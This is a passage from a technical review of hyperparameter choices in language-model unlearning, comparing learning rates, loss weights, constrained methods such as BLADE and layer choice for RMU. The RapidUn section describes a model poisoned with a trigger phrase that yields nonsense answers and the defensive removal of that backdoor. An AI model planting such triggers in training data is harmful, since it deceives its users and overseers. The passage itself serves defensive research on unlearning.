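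The learning-rate schedule makes runs with different numbers of epochs harder to compare. In Choi and colleagues' schedule, the rate falls to zero by the end of the tenth epoch. The first five epochs account for 72 percent of the largest distance the weights could move over all ten. A run planned for five epochs could cover only 50 percent of that distance because its rate would fall sooner, so it is not equivalent to a fifth-epoch checkpoint from the longer run. The last three of the ten epochs contribute only 10 percent, so a curve may flatten near the end only because the learning rate has become very small.

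A number of epochs that works well on TOFU may not suit knowledge from pretraining. Chew and colleagues ran NPO with identical settings on real faces and landmarks and on invented ones they had added by fine-tuning. Scores for the invented ones fell sharply within the first epoch, while scores for the real ones declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, because some methods removed almost nothing and others caused a complete collapse. Someone who tunes the number of epochs on fictitious authors may therefore stop too soon when the target is a real person.

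### Learning rate and 4-bit quantization

A low learning rate can produce good scores that do not last. Many users compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits; a four-bit weight can take only 16 values. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, cite earlier work in which a higher learning rate made forgetting more robust to quantization.

The distances calculated above may explain this. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so that the 16 four-bit values are about 0.0133 apart. If unlearning moves each weight by 0.0013, about one in ten will round to a different value than before, and the rest will round to the values they would have had without unlearning. At a learning rate five times higher, weights can move by 0.0065, and about half will round to a different value. With eight bits, the values are only 0.0008 apart, so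 even the smaller movement usually changes the result.

This calculation is only a rough guide. Most weights move less than the maximum, and the weights that do change value change by 0.0133, so part of the unlearning remains in a coarser form. Practical methods such as GPTQ, which Lang and colleagues used, also adjust the rounding to limit errors in the layer's output.

Lang and colleagues varied the optimizer, running NPO on both parts of MUSE with Sophia, ordinary Adam, and versions of Adam that compress the update to eight bits or one bit. The one-bit version keeps only the sign of each weight's update. Before quantization, the four optimizers gave similar results. After 4-bit quantization, much more of the forgotten text and knowledge came back with Adam and Sophia than with one-bit Adam, and Sophia did worst. Utility also rose, because quantization had undone some of the unlearning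 and the damage that came with it.

They conclude that simpler optimizers can make forgetting more robust, because noisier updates lead to solutions that are harder to disturb. Another possible explanation is how far the weights move. One-bit Adam moves every weight by the full learning rate at each update, while ordinary Adam takes smaller steps where the gradient is inconsistent. At equal learning rates, one-bit Adam should therefore move many weights further, so that more of them cross a rounding boundary.

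Choi and colleagues' results fit the distance explanation better than the idea that cruder optimizers make unlearning harder to undo. They tried to undo unlearning by fine-tuning the model on a tenth of the forget set, rather than by quantizing it. With GradDiff, NPO and RMU, less of the forgotten text came back after unlearning with SOAP than with AdamW, although SOAP is the more elaborate optimizer. For RMU, SOAP had also moved the model's activations on the forget set further from their original values. But quantization and fine-tuning disturb a model in different ways, and neither group of experiments isolates distance as the cause.

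The learning rate for a model that will run at 4-bit precision should be chosen using a sweep that includes evaluation after quantization. If two rates give similar scores at full precision, the higher one is the safer starting point, as long as it preserves the model's utility.

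## The balance between forgetting and retaining

The forget weight γ and the retain weight α set how much each loss counts in an update. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss, the total gradient is

$$g=\gamma g_f+\alpha g_r=\alpha\left(\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\,g_f+g_r\right)$$

The ratio γ/α sets the direction of $g$, and the factor α in front changes only its length. With plain gradient descent, doubling both weights would double every step. AdamW divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the doubling cancels out. The overall scale then matters only through the tiny constant in AdamW's denominator and through gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a fixed length.

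A grid that varies both weights therefore wastes runs. With values of 0.5, 1 and 2 for each weight, nine runs cover only five different ratios.

### A model with one parameter

A very small model shows what the ratio does. Suppose unlearning moves the model a distance θ in a single direction. Forgetting grows in proportion to the distance, as $k\theta$, so the forget loss is $-k\theta$. The retain loss starts at its minimum and rises as $h\theta^2/2$. The total loss and its minimum are then

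$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\gamma k\theta+\frac{\alpha h}{2}\theta^2,\qquad \theta^*=\frac{\gamma k}{\alpha h}$$

At this point, forgetting is $k\theta^*=\gamma k^2/(\alpha h)$ and the retain damage is $h\theta^{*2}/2=\gamma^2k^2/(2\alpha^2h)$. Doubling $\gamma/\alpha$ therefore doubles forgetting and quadruples the damage. With $k=h=1$, a ratio of 1 gives forgetting of 1 and damage of 0.5, while a ratio of 2 gives 2 for both. Because the retain loss is flat at its minimum, the first small amount of forgetting does almost no damage, and each further increase of the same size does more.

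If a user requires forgetting of at least $F$ and accepts damage of at most $D$, the working range is

$$\frac{Fh}{k^2}\ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{2Dh}}{k}$$

The upper end of the range of workable ratios divided by the lower end is $(k/F)\sqrt{2D/h}$. Halving the required forgetting doubles this factor, but doubling it by relaxing the utility requirement means allowing four times as much damage. If the factor is below 1, no ratio works, so a finer sweep won't help and the user needs a different forget loss or different retain data.

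The model also shows why the ratio may have no effect in a short run. AdamW moves θ by about one learning rate η per update, so it needs about $\theta^*/\eta$ updates to reach the balance. In a shorter run, only the learning rate and the number of updates matter. (In a real network the ratio also changes the direction of movement, so it has some effect from early on.)

### When no balance exists

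The retain loss rises as a square only near its minimum. Further out, the cross-entropy loss grows roughly in proportion to the logits, and a better description is $h(\sqrt{1+\theta^2}-1)$, which starts as $h\theta^2/2$ and straightens into a line with slope $h$. The gradient-ascent loss also keeps falling in proportion to the logits. Setting the total slope to zero gives

$$\gamma k=\alpha h\frac{\theta}{\sqrt{1+\theta^2}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta^*=\frac{q}{\sqrt{1-q^2}},\qquad q=\frac{\gamma k}{\alpha h}$$

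The run settles at a distance of 0.58 when $q$ is 0.5, 2.1 when it is 0.9 and 7.0 when it is 0.99. When $q$ is 1 or more, there is no solution, because at every distance the forget term lowers the total loss by more than the retain term raises it. The model then keeps moving away until the run ends. GradDiff has this kind of forget loss, so when $q$ is near 1, a small change in the weights can make a mild run collapse.

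A bounded forget loss avoids this problem. Its slope eventually approaches zero while the retain loss keeps rising, so the two balance at some point for any ratio of their weights. That point may still be too far from the original model to be useful.

### The JensUn sweeps

JensUn, the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025), uses two losses based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and can't exceed $\log 2$. On the forget set, the loss compares the model's predictions with a refusal, "No idea", repeated to the length of the original answer. On the retain set, the loss compares the model's predictions with those of the original model.

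Their argument for this choice concerns the start of a run. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the next token of the refusal. The total size of the gradient on the logits is

$$2(1-p)\ \text{ for the KL divergence},\qquad p(1-p)\log\frac{1+p}{p}\ \text{ for Jensen–Shannon}$$

At $p=0.001$ these are 2.0 and 0.007. The retain gradient is zero at the start because the model hasn't changed yet, so no retain weight can oppose the first update. With the KL divergence, the forget gradient is largest at this point, and in Singh and colleagues' experiment the model lost response quality early and never recovered it. Gradient size can't be the whole explanation, because they trained with AdamW, which cancels most of a uniform difference in scale. JensUn's advantage more likely comes from the updates after the first, when its forget and retain gradients stay similar in size.

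Singh and colleagues ran their sweeps on a three-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 questions about five little-known historical events, such as the Cod Wars. A question counts as forgotten only if the model answers none of its 15 paraphrases correctly, whether they are asked alone or after three unrelated questions with answers. By this measure, the original model could answer 76 percent of the questions. To measure response quality, they had a language model compare the unlearned model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 0.5 means equal quality.

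Raising the learning rate improved forgetting but usually damaged the model. For GradDiff, raising it from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ lowered forget accuracy from 42 percent to zero and the win rate from 0.26 to 0.21. For SimNPO, going from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ lowered forget accuracy from 29 to 8 percent, but MMLU fell from 58 to 46 and the win rate from 0.12 to 0.01. RMU improved up to 7 × 10⁻⁵, but at 10⁻⁴ it forgot slightly less and its win rate dropped from 0.38 to 0.20.

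The paper states that a higher forget weight has the same effect as a higher learning rate, but the table it cites varies only the learning rate. Its other sweep, which varies the retain weight, supplies the missing evidence, because halving the retain weight under AdamW is equivalent to doubling the forget weight. The next table shows part of that sweep. Retain accuracy is measured on the questions used in training.

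| Method | Retain weight | Forget accuracy, % | Win rate | MMLU | Retain accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 76 | 0.50 | 59.6 | 52.6 |
| JensUn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.48 | 58.6 | 49.2 |
| JensUn | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 58.2 | 49.1 |
| JensUn | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 59.5 | 48.8 |
| JensUn | 3 | 38 | 0.52 | 59.8 | 49.3 |
| JensUn | 5 | 48 | 0.52 | 59.8 | 50.3 |
| GradDiff | 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 58.4 | 58.9 |
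| GradDiff | 0.8 | 8 | 0.31 | 59.6 | 78.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.95 | 16 | 0.29 | 60.3 | 79.9 |
| GradDiff | 0.98 | 67 | 0.18 | 60.1 | 84.4 |
| RMU | 0.5 | 19 | 0.38 | 56.6 | 51.8 |
| RMU | 1.2 | 25 | 0.44 | 56.1 | 53.3 |
| SimNPO | 0.5 | 25 | 0.07 | 58.1 | 74.2 |
| SimNPO | 1.1 | 33 | 0.10 | 58.1 | 78.4 |

If a run needs a forget accuracy of at most 5 percent and a win rate of at least 0.45 to pass, JensUn passes at retain-loss weights from 0.5 to 2, a factor of four. The range may extend lower, because the sweep stops at 0.5. Above 2, the method suddenly stops forgetting, while its win rate hardly changes. This could be because a strong retain loss keeps the model near its starting point, where the gradient of the forget loss nearly vanishes. Failing to forget is the safer failure for a user who checks the result, because the model is easy to retrain with a lower weight.

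No other method in the sweep passes at any weight tested, but Singh and colleagues varied the retain weight by a factor of only 2 to 2.4 for these methods, compared with ten for JensUn. The RMU rows also match a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, whereas the final comparison used 7 × 10⁻⁵. The sweep omits NPO, although a larger retain weight might improve its retain accuracy, which was 15 to 25 percent in the learning-rate sweep. Singh and colleagues did vary the weight for a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, but they kept the value with the lowest forget accuracy, which was also the smallest they tried. A selection rule that ignores utility will often choose the smallest weight.

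GradDiff's jump from 16 to 67 percent is oddly large for a change of only 3 percent in the retain weight. All the retain weights are below 1, so the forget weight may have been one minus the retain weight. The ratio of forget weight to retain weight, γ/α, would then have fallen from 0.053 to 0.020. However, Singh and colleagues describe the forget weight as fixed. If it was, the jump is probably noise or a very sharp threshold.

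Which methods lie on the frontier depends on the measure of utility. Only JensUn does when utility is measured by win rate. On MMLU, JensUn shares the frontier with GradDiff, whose run at 0.95 beats JensUn's runs at 3 and 5 on both scores. On retain accuracy, the frontier consists of GradDiff and SimNPO instead. This last result is weak evidence about preserved knowledge, because these two methods train on the retain answers and end up getting more of them right than the original model did. The win rate is the most informative of the three measures, but it is based on 100 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 0.05. At low forget accuracy, the gap between JensUn and the other methods is large relative to this error, but the differences among JensUn's own runs are not.

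### RapidUn's forgetting strength

The second sweep concerns a behavior instead of facts. Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on instruction data in which about a tenth of the examples contained a trigger phrase and a nonsensical science-fiction answer. They then tried to remove this behavior using 40 of the poisoned examples and 120 clean ones. RapidUn uses the GradDiff objective, but first gives each example a fixed weight based on an estimate of how strongly it influences the others. The weights in each set average 1, so γ still sets the forgetting strength, with α at 1.

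Attack success in the table is the share of triggered prompts that still produce the unwanted text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts clean answers, so lower is better for both.

| Forgetting strength | Attack success, known triggers | Attack success, new variants | Clean perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.84 | 0.46 | 50.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 44.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 44.5 |
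| 1 | 0.15 | 0.096 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.090 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.087 | 46.8 |

Successive doublings of the strength lower attack success on known triggers by 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and raise perplexity by 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.3. The damage therefore accelerates, as in the one-parameter model, but forgetting levels off instead of doubling, partly because attack success cannot fall below zero. At a strength of 1, the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.2 for perplexity and 0.01 for attack success. Only the rise in perplexity at strengths above 1 is well outside this variation.

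No run collapses over a sixteenfold range, even though the forget loss has no lower bound. This is probably because the runs are short. They make two passes over a small dataset and train only LoRA corrections, so the model may never change enough for the missing bound to matter. The range without collapse could be much narrower in longer runs.

RapidUn also has a less visible balance setting, its sampling ratio. Zhao and colleagues draw three clean examples for each poisoned one, with a batch size of 1. If each update uses one example, the clean examples count three times as much on average, and a nominal forget-to-retain ratio of 1 is effectively closer to a third. Two papers can therefore report the same γ and α but weight the losses differently.

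The choice of retain examples also affects the balance. Zhao and colleagues varied how similar the clean examples were to the poisoned ones. With equal weights for all examples, moving from the least to the most similar raised perplexity from 45.2 to 48.5 and attack success from 0.24 to 0.34. With RapidUn's weights, perplexity rose from 44.4 to 45.1 and attack success from 0.15 to 0.17. When the two sets are similar, their gradients conflict more, and using one ratio for all examples gives worse perplexity and attack success.

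### Normalizing the gradients

A fixed ratio has a further weakness: it multiplies gradients whose sizes change during the run. If the forget gradient is ten times as long as the retain gradient, equal weights give the forget loss ten times the influence. Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, remove this effect by dividing each gradient by its own length. Let $g_F$ and $g_R$ be the gradients of the ordinary training loss on the forget and retain sets. Their method, NGDiff (normalized gradient difference), makes the update

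$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\left(\frac{g_R}{\lVert g_R\rVert}-\frac{g_F}{\lVert g_F\rVert}\right)$$

This is GradDiff with a ratio γ/α of $\lVert g_R\rVert/\lVert g_F\rVert$, recalculated at every update.

Suppose a model has two weights, with retain gradient $g_R=(0.3,\,0.4)$ and forget gradient $g_F=(4,\,3)$. NGDiff divides each gradient by its length, 0.5 and 5, to get (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and so moves the weights by η(0.2, −0.2). To a first approximation, this changes the retain loss by −0.02η and the forget-set loss by +0.2η, so both improve. GradDiff with equal weights would move by η(3.7, 2.6), which raises the forget-set loss by 22.6η but also raises the retain loss by 2.15η. For the same increase in forget-set loss, NGDiff has to move the weights about seven times as far as GradDiff.

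Jin and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small NGDiff step never makes either loss worse to first order. If φ is the angle between the gradients, the retain loss changes by $-\eta\lVert g_R\rVert(1-\cos\varphi)$ and the forget-set loss by $+\eta\lVert g_F\rVert(1-\cos\varphi)$. When the gradients are parallel, both changes are zero and the method stops. This happens in the one-parameter model, where every step that forgets also does damage. NGDiff depends on directions that separate the two sets, and it has no setting for accepting some damage in return for more forgetting.

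They also choose the learning rate automatically, without using the forget set. Every ten updates, they measure the retain loss at the current weights, one step ahead and one step back, fit a parabola through the three values and take the step size that minimizes it. If the loss is 0.100 now, 0.095 one step ahead and 0.109 one step back, the parabola is lowest 1.75 steps ahead, so the learning rate rises by 75 percent.

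Jin and colleagues compared NGDiff to three fixed pairs of weights on forget10. Each cell below gives memorization of the forget set (which should be low), then utility, measured here as word overlap on retain questions. Both were about 1 before unlearning.

| Model | α 0.9, γ 0.1 | α 0.5, γ 0.5 | α 0.1, γ 0.9 | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.75 |
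| Falcon-1B | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.43 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.01 / 1.00 |

Their thresholds are memorization below 0.1 and at least 70 percent of the original utility. None of the fifteen runs with fixed weights meets both, while NGDiff does on four of the five models. The same weights also affect models very differently. Setting α to 0.9 leaves most of Llama 2's memorization intact but removes almost all of Falcon's.

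The table makes normalization look more beneficial than it is, however. The fixed ratios are 0.11, 1 and 9, and for Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 the best value probably lies between 0.11 and 1. (Jin and colleagues tried values in between on Phi-1.5, and NGDiff still had the better trade-off.) NGDiff was also the only method in the table that used the automatic learning rate. On Phi-1.5, NGDiff with a manually tuned learning rate had a utility of 0.61, which misses the threshold. The automatic rate was not enough for GradDiff either, which scored 0.20 for memorization and 0.42 for utility with α at 0.9, so both normalization and the automatic rate seem to matter.

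Even with normalization, NGDiff still needs a good step size. With a fixed step size of 10⁻⁵, it failed to forget, and at 10⁻⁴ word overlap on the retain set fell to about 50 percent. The automatic rule replaces the search for a step size, but it requires two extra evaluations of the retain loss every ten updates.

### Raising the retain weight when utility falls

Constrained methods start from a limit on the damage. The user chooses a bound $b$ for the retain loss, and the method adjusts α during the run to keep the loss below it. In PDU, a primal-dual method by Entesari and colleagues, the weight rises and falls at the same rate, according to Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*. The standard form of such an update has two steps. The first changes the model's weights to reduce $\mathcal{L}_f+\alpha_t(\mathcal{L}_r-b)$, and the second changes the retain weight:

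$$\alpha_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ \alpha_t+\eta_\alpha(\mathcal{L}_r-b)\big)$$

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list $b = 0.3$ and $\eta_\alpha = 5$ as PDU's settings on TOFU. At these values, a retain loss of 0.34 raises α by 0.2, and a loss of 0.26 lowers it by the same amount.

BLADE, their own method, trains only LoRA corrections and makes one update as follows:

1. It takes three ordinary training steps on the retain set to repair earlier damage.
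2. It calculates the forget loss, which is $\max(0,\ 0.7\log V-H)$ for each token. $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how uncertain it is, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens, the loss reaches zero once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 3,800 of them. Beyond that point, the token has no effect.
3. It measures the retain loss on a new batch and changes the model's weights to reduce

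$$\mathcal{L}_f+\alpha_t(\mathcal{L}_r-b)+\frac{\rho}{2}\max(0,\ \mathcal{L}_r-b)^2$$

4. It raises α by ρ times the excess if the retain loss is above the bound. If the loss is below the bound, it lowers α by only a tenth of ρ times the difference.

At the default ρ of 0.1, an excess of 0.04 over the bound raises α by 0.004, while a shortfall of 0.04 lowers it by 0.0004, so it takes ten such updates below the bound to undo one above it. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues attribute PDU's oscillating retain loss to its equal rates of adjustment in both directions. The speed of adjustment could also explain the oscillation, since PDU's coefficient of 5 is fifty times BLADE's, although the two forget losses may not be on the same scale.

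PDU sometimes outperforms BLADE. On the three-billion-parameter Llama model, its combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.857 on forget10, compared with 0.836 for BLADE, and it also led on the news part of MUSE, 0.577 to 0.544. But PDU's score fell to 0.005 with a forget set four times as large, and to 0.02 after two successive unlearning requests. BLADE stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 in both tests. When the forget loss has no floor, the retain weight can evidently rise too late to prevent a collapse. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran PDU with one configuration per benchmark, so another bound or a slower adjustment might have prevented this.

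### BLADE's 120 runs

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also ran the largest sweep of a constrained method. They varied five settings one at a time, testing eight values of each on three benchmarks: forget01, MUSE's books and the privacy part of KnowUndo, which covers copyrighted and private text. They set the bound at 0.75 to 3.2 times the model's initial retain loss. They varied the entropy threshold from 0.1 to 1, ρ from 0.01 to 2, the relative speed at which α falls from 0.01 to 1, and the learning rate of the repair steps from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻³.

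Changing any one setting moved the combined score by at most 0.045 on TOFU, 0.063 on KnowUndo and 0.07 on MUSE's books. On TOFU, three of the five settings changed the score by less than 0.01. The proposed explanation for this stability is that the retain weight, which followed visibly different paths in different runs, compensated for the changes.

In one run on MUSE's books, utility collapsed when ρ was 0.5, five times the default. The reported maximum variation of 0.07 cannot include this run, because the score is a harmonic mean and a collapse in utility would pull it much further below the 0.82 or so that BLADE normally reaches there. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues say the penalty overwhelmed the retain signal, but the penalty itself pushes the retain loss down. They also mention no failure at higher values, up to 2, so the cause may be an instability that affects only some runs. Repeating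 the run with several seeds would show whether it is.

The sweep leaves out the learning rate of the forgetting step. Apart from the size of the LoRA correction and the maximum run length, this rate is one of only two settings that changed between benchmarks. BLADE also rescales it once during each run, by a factor between 0.3 and 3, and adds repair steps when the retain loss exceeds twice the bound. These safeguards may account for some of the stability. The sweep also varied only one setting at a time, so it did not test interactions between settings.

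The speed at which α falls has little effect on the score. At the highest speed tested, α falls as fast as it rises, and the score still stayed within the margins above. BLADE's stability in a single unlearning run therefore does not depend on α falling more slowly than it rises. Other parts of BLADE matter more. In a separate test on MUSE's books, removing the constraint lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.23, and training all weights instead of LoRA corrections lowered it to 0.46.

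The combined score also hides over-unlearning. On TOFU it keeps rising as the forget answers become less probable, so BLADE scores about 0.80 and the retain model only 0.66 to 0.68. BLADE's PrivLeak scores, between 50 and 88, also suggest over-unlearning. The sweep shows that BLADE removes the answers and keeps utility across many settings, but not that it resembles a retain model across a wide range of settings.

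### A bound in place of a ratio

A constrained method still has a balance to choose, but in different units. In the one-parameter model, a bound $b$ on the retain damage gives

$$\theta^*=\sqrt{2b/h},\qquad \text{forgetting}=k\sqrt{2b/h}$$

and α settles at $k/\sqrt{2bh}$ when γ is 1. Making the bound four times too large doubles forgetting and quadruples the damage. The same error in γ/α would multiply forgetting by four and damage by sixteen. A bound is therefore a more forgiving setting. It is also easier to guess, because the user can measure the retain loss before the run, whereas a ratio has no natural scale and the best one for GradDiff can differ a hundredfold between datasets.

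Researchers still have to choose a value for the bound. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues write that theirs requires no manual calibration across benchmarks, but they set it to 0.85 times the initial retain loss on TOFU and 3.2 times on MUSE and KnowUndo. The first value requires the model to improve on the retain set, while the second lets its loss more than triple. Their sweep suggests that this change was mostly unnecessary, since varying the multiple over nearly the same range moved the score by at most 0.07. For PDU, they raised the bound from 0.3 on TOFU to 1.5 on the other two benchmarks and cut the adjustment rate from 5 to 1, but published no sweep of either setting.

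Automatic balancing also takes time. On forget10 with the one-billion-parameter model, a BLADE run took 12.8 minutes and a GradDiff run 2.2, so a user could try five retain weights with GradDiff in the time of one BLADE run. BLADE needed about half the memory, 12 GB instead of 24. On MUSE's books, BLADE took only 2.6 times as long as GradDiff, which makes it the better choice if its default settings work well there. So far, the only such sweeps of JensUn, RapidUn, NGDiff and BLADE come from the groups that developed them. It would be a much harder test if an outside group ran these methods on new data, starting from the published defaults.

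## Layer choice and steering strength in representation methods

Like the methods above, RMU has a retain weight to balance, but it also requires choosing a layer and a steering coefficient, which sets how far to push the activations at that layer. These two choices depend on each other because activations usually have larger Euclidean norms in later layers. A coefficient that removes a subject at layer 7 can leave it intact at layer 20.

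### What one RMU update does

Before training, RMU creates the direction $u$ by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each component and scaling the vector to length 1. Each update then changes the weights of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ to lower the loss. The forget part of the loss moves layer $\ell$'s activations on forget data toward $cu$, and the retain part, multiplied by α, keeps its activations on retain data close to their original values. Layers after $\ell$ do not affect the activations at $\ell$, so they receive no gradient.

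*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives a range of 0 to 1 for the components of the random direction $u$, so no component is negative. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two such directions have a cosine of about 0.75, whereas directions with random signs would be nearly perpendicular. Different seeds therefore produce similar targets, and $u$ probably matters less than the other settings.

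For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 32 layers, the 2024 WMDP recipe reads activations at layer 7, trains layers 5 to 7, and sets $c$ to 6.5 and α to 1,200. In each of the three trained layers, the reference code changes only the output projection matrix of the feedforward block. Tian and Zhou object in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* that this choice of layer rests on intuition and empirical results rather than theory.

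### Why one coefficient does not fit every layer

Suppose a forget activation has length $n$ and is perpendicular to $u$, and the trained layers learn to add $cu$ to it while leaving the rest alone. Its new length is $\sqrt{n^2+c^2}$. Each later layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so what counts is how much of the rescaled input is still the token's own content:

$$\text{share of own content}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{n^2+c^2}}$$

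The table applies this to an early layer with activations of length 2 and a late layer with activations of length 50. These lengths are invented for illustration.

| Layer | Usual length | $c$ | Cosine with $u$ after the shift | Share of own content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | 2 | 6.5 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| late | 50 | 6.5 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| late | 50 | 250 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| early | 2 | 250 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

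A $c$ of 6.5 overwhelms most of what the activation carried at the early layer, and the shift removes 91 percent of the forget loss. The same shift at the late layer barely changes the activation and removes 2 percent of the loss. Reducing the loss further would require three layers to cancel nearly everything the earlier layers had added, which differs from token to token.

A $c$ of 250 works at the late layer but is risky at the early one, because it also weakens the retain loss relative to the forget loss. With $c$ at 6.5 and α at 1,200, retain activations need to drift by only 0.2 before the retain term equals the whole initial forget loss. With $c$ at 250 and the same α, they would need to drift by 7, more than three times their usual length. Tuning $c$ with α fixed therefore changes both the steering strength and the relative weight of the retain loss.

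Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, found this pattern in Zephyr-7B. They kept $c$ at 6.5 and ran RMU at every layer from 3 to 31. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10, where the norms of the forget activations started below 6.5 and grew toward it during training. At layers 11 to 31, the norms started above 6.5 and hardly changed, and the model kept its knowledge.

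Dang and colleagues also varied $c$. Higher values aligned the forget activations more closely with $u$, until nearly all had a cosine similarity close to 1. They also made WMDP accuracy fall faster, but large values significantly reduced MMLU accuracy. In a separate test on unmodified models, they added a fixed noise vector to an activation and found that deeper layers reacted to it less. Deeper layers may need stronger steering for this reason too.

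### Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues' remedy is to measure the target in units of the activation's own length. Adaptive RMU replaces $cu$ with

$$\beta\,\lVert h_{\text{frozen}}(x)\rVert\,u$$

where $h_{\text{frozen}}(x)$ is the original model's activation on the forget text and β is a scaling factor, unrelated to the β in NPO. With β at 5, the target length in the example above becomes 10 at the early layer and 250 at the late one, and the share of own content is 0.20 at both.

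Adaptive RMU was tested with β values of 2, 3, 5 and 10, and the reported results use 5. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered average WMDP accuracy more than RMU did, by 13.1 points on biology and 3.6 on cybersecurity at layers 3 to 10, and by 15.6 and 9.6 points at the later layers. These averages overstate its advantage because they include layers where RMU fails, which nobody would choose in practice. At layer 7, RMU lowered biology accuracy from 63.7 to 28.8 percent, cybersecurity from 43.5 to 28.8, and MMLU from 58.1 to 56.8. Adaptive RMU lowered them further, to 23.7, 26.5 and 55.0, so it removed more of the targeted knowledge but also did more damage to general performance. The RMU baseline used only one value of $c$, and a higher one might have given the same trade-off.

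The method also still requires choosing a layer. The next table shows part of Dang and colleagues' layer sweep on three other models, with β fixed at 5. Each cell gives percent accuracy on WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and MMLU. Random guessing scores 25% on all three.

| Layer | Yi-6B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| before unlearning | 64.8 / 41.1 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 43.9 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 44.1 / 58.7 |
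| 3 | 65.0 / 40.7 / 60.1 | 46.4 / 32.5 / 60.7 | 28.0 / 42.1 / 54.5 |
| 5 | 35.2 / 37.7 / 59.4 | 28.2 / 24.5 / 59.7 | 27.6 / 24.8 / 54.9 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 25.5 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 26.8 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 8 | 63.3 / 39.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 27.3 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 26.6 / 47.3 |
| 11 | 27.4 / 26.1 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 32.3 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 25.7 / 35.1 |
| 14 | 25.4 / 24.2 / 55.6 | 59.6 / 29.9 / 61.8 | 35.6 / 31.6 / 51.5 |
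| 17 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 28.0 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 27.5 / 56.7 |
| 21 | 41.0 / 26.7 / 59.3 | 33.7 / 28.6 / 60.8 | 42.0 / 26.6 / 58.1 |
| 31 | 64.8 / 40.6 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 43.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 43.4 / 58.2 |

Suppose a run passes if its biology score is at most 35 percent, its cybersecurity score is at most 30 percent, and its MMLU score falls by at most 5 points. Of the 29 layers in the full sweep, six pass for Yi, five for Llama 3 and six for Mistral. Layer 7, the original choice, is the only one that passes for all three models, which supports that choice even though it has no theoretical justification.

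The layers where unlearning works are not contiguous. In Yi, unlearning is effective at layers 7 and 9 but removes almost nothing at layer 8, which no rule based on depth would predict. The layer 8 result could be due to an unlucky run, and repeating it with new seeds would show whether it was.

The models also fail in different ways. Llama 3 never loses more than 2.4 points on MMLU, so its failures all come from unlearning too little, and a larger β might fix some of them. Mistral at layer 11 forgets thoroughly but drops to 35.1 on MMLU, which suggests β was too high there. Scaling the target to the activations removes one source of variation between layers, but the best β still varies.

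At layer 31, the last in the sweep, almost nothing changes in any of the models. The learning rate is a likely reason. Dang and colleagues used 500 updates at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, so AdamW could move each weight by only about 0.025, however distant the target. Where activations have large norms, that may be too little to reach a target with five times the norm.

Dang and colleagues argue that Adaptive RMU removes the need to search for $c$ at each layer, although they acknowledge that they still chose β by grid search. This reduces the search only if one β suits every layer, and in these tables no single β does.

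### The values people search

Published searches for $c$ cover very different ranges. Dorna and colleagues tried 1 to 100 in OpenUnlearning, Li and colleagues 0.5 to 100 in work on model beliefs, and Chew and colleagues 20 to 300 in GEMMU. The original value of 6.5 is below GEMMU's entire range. These searches do not necessarily conflict, because they used different models and layers, and a $c$ of 20 may have a weak effect in one network and a very strong one in another. Dividing $c$ by the average length of the forget activations would make the values comparable, and a user can measure that length with one pass over the forget set before choosing a grid.

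The retain weight α varies as much. *Forget What Comes Next* searches values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,200 for RMU on WMDP biology and on MUSE's news articles. On TOFU, it also tries reading layers 6, 11 and 15 instead of 7, and moves the three trained layers with the reading layer.

### RMU with different optimizers

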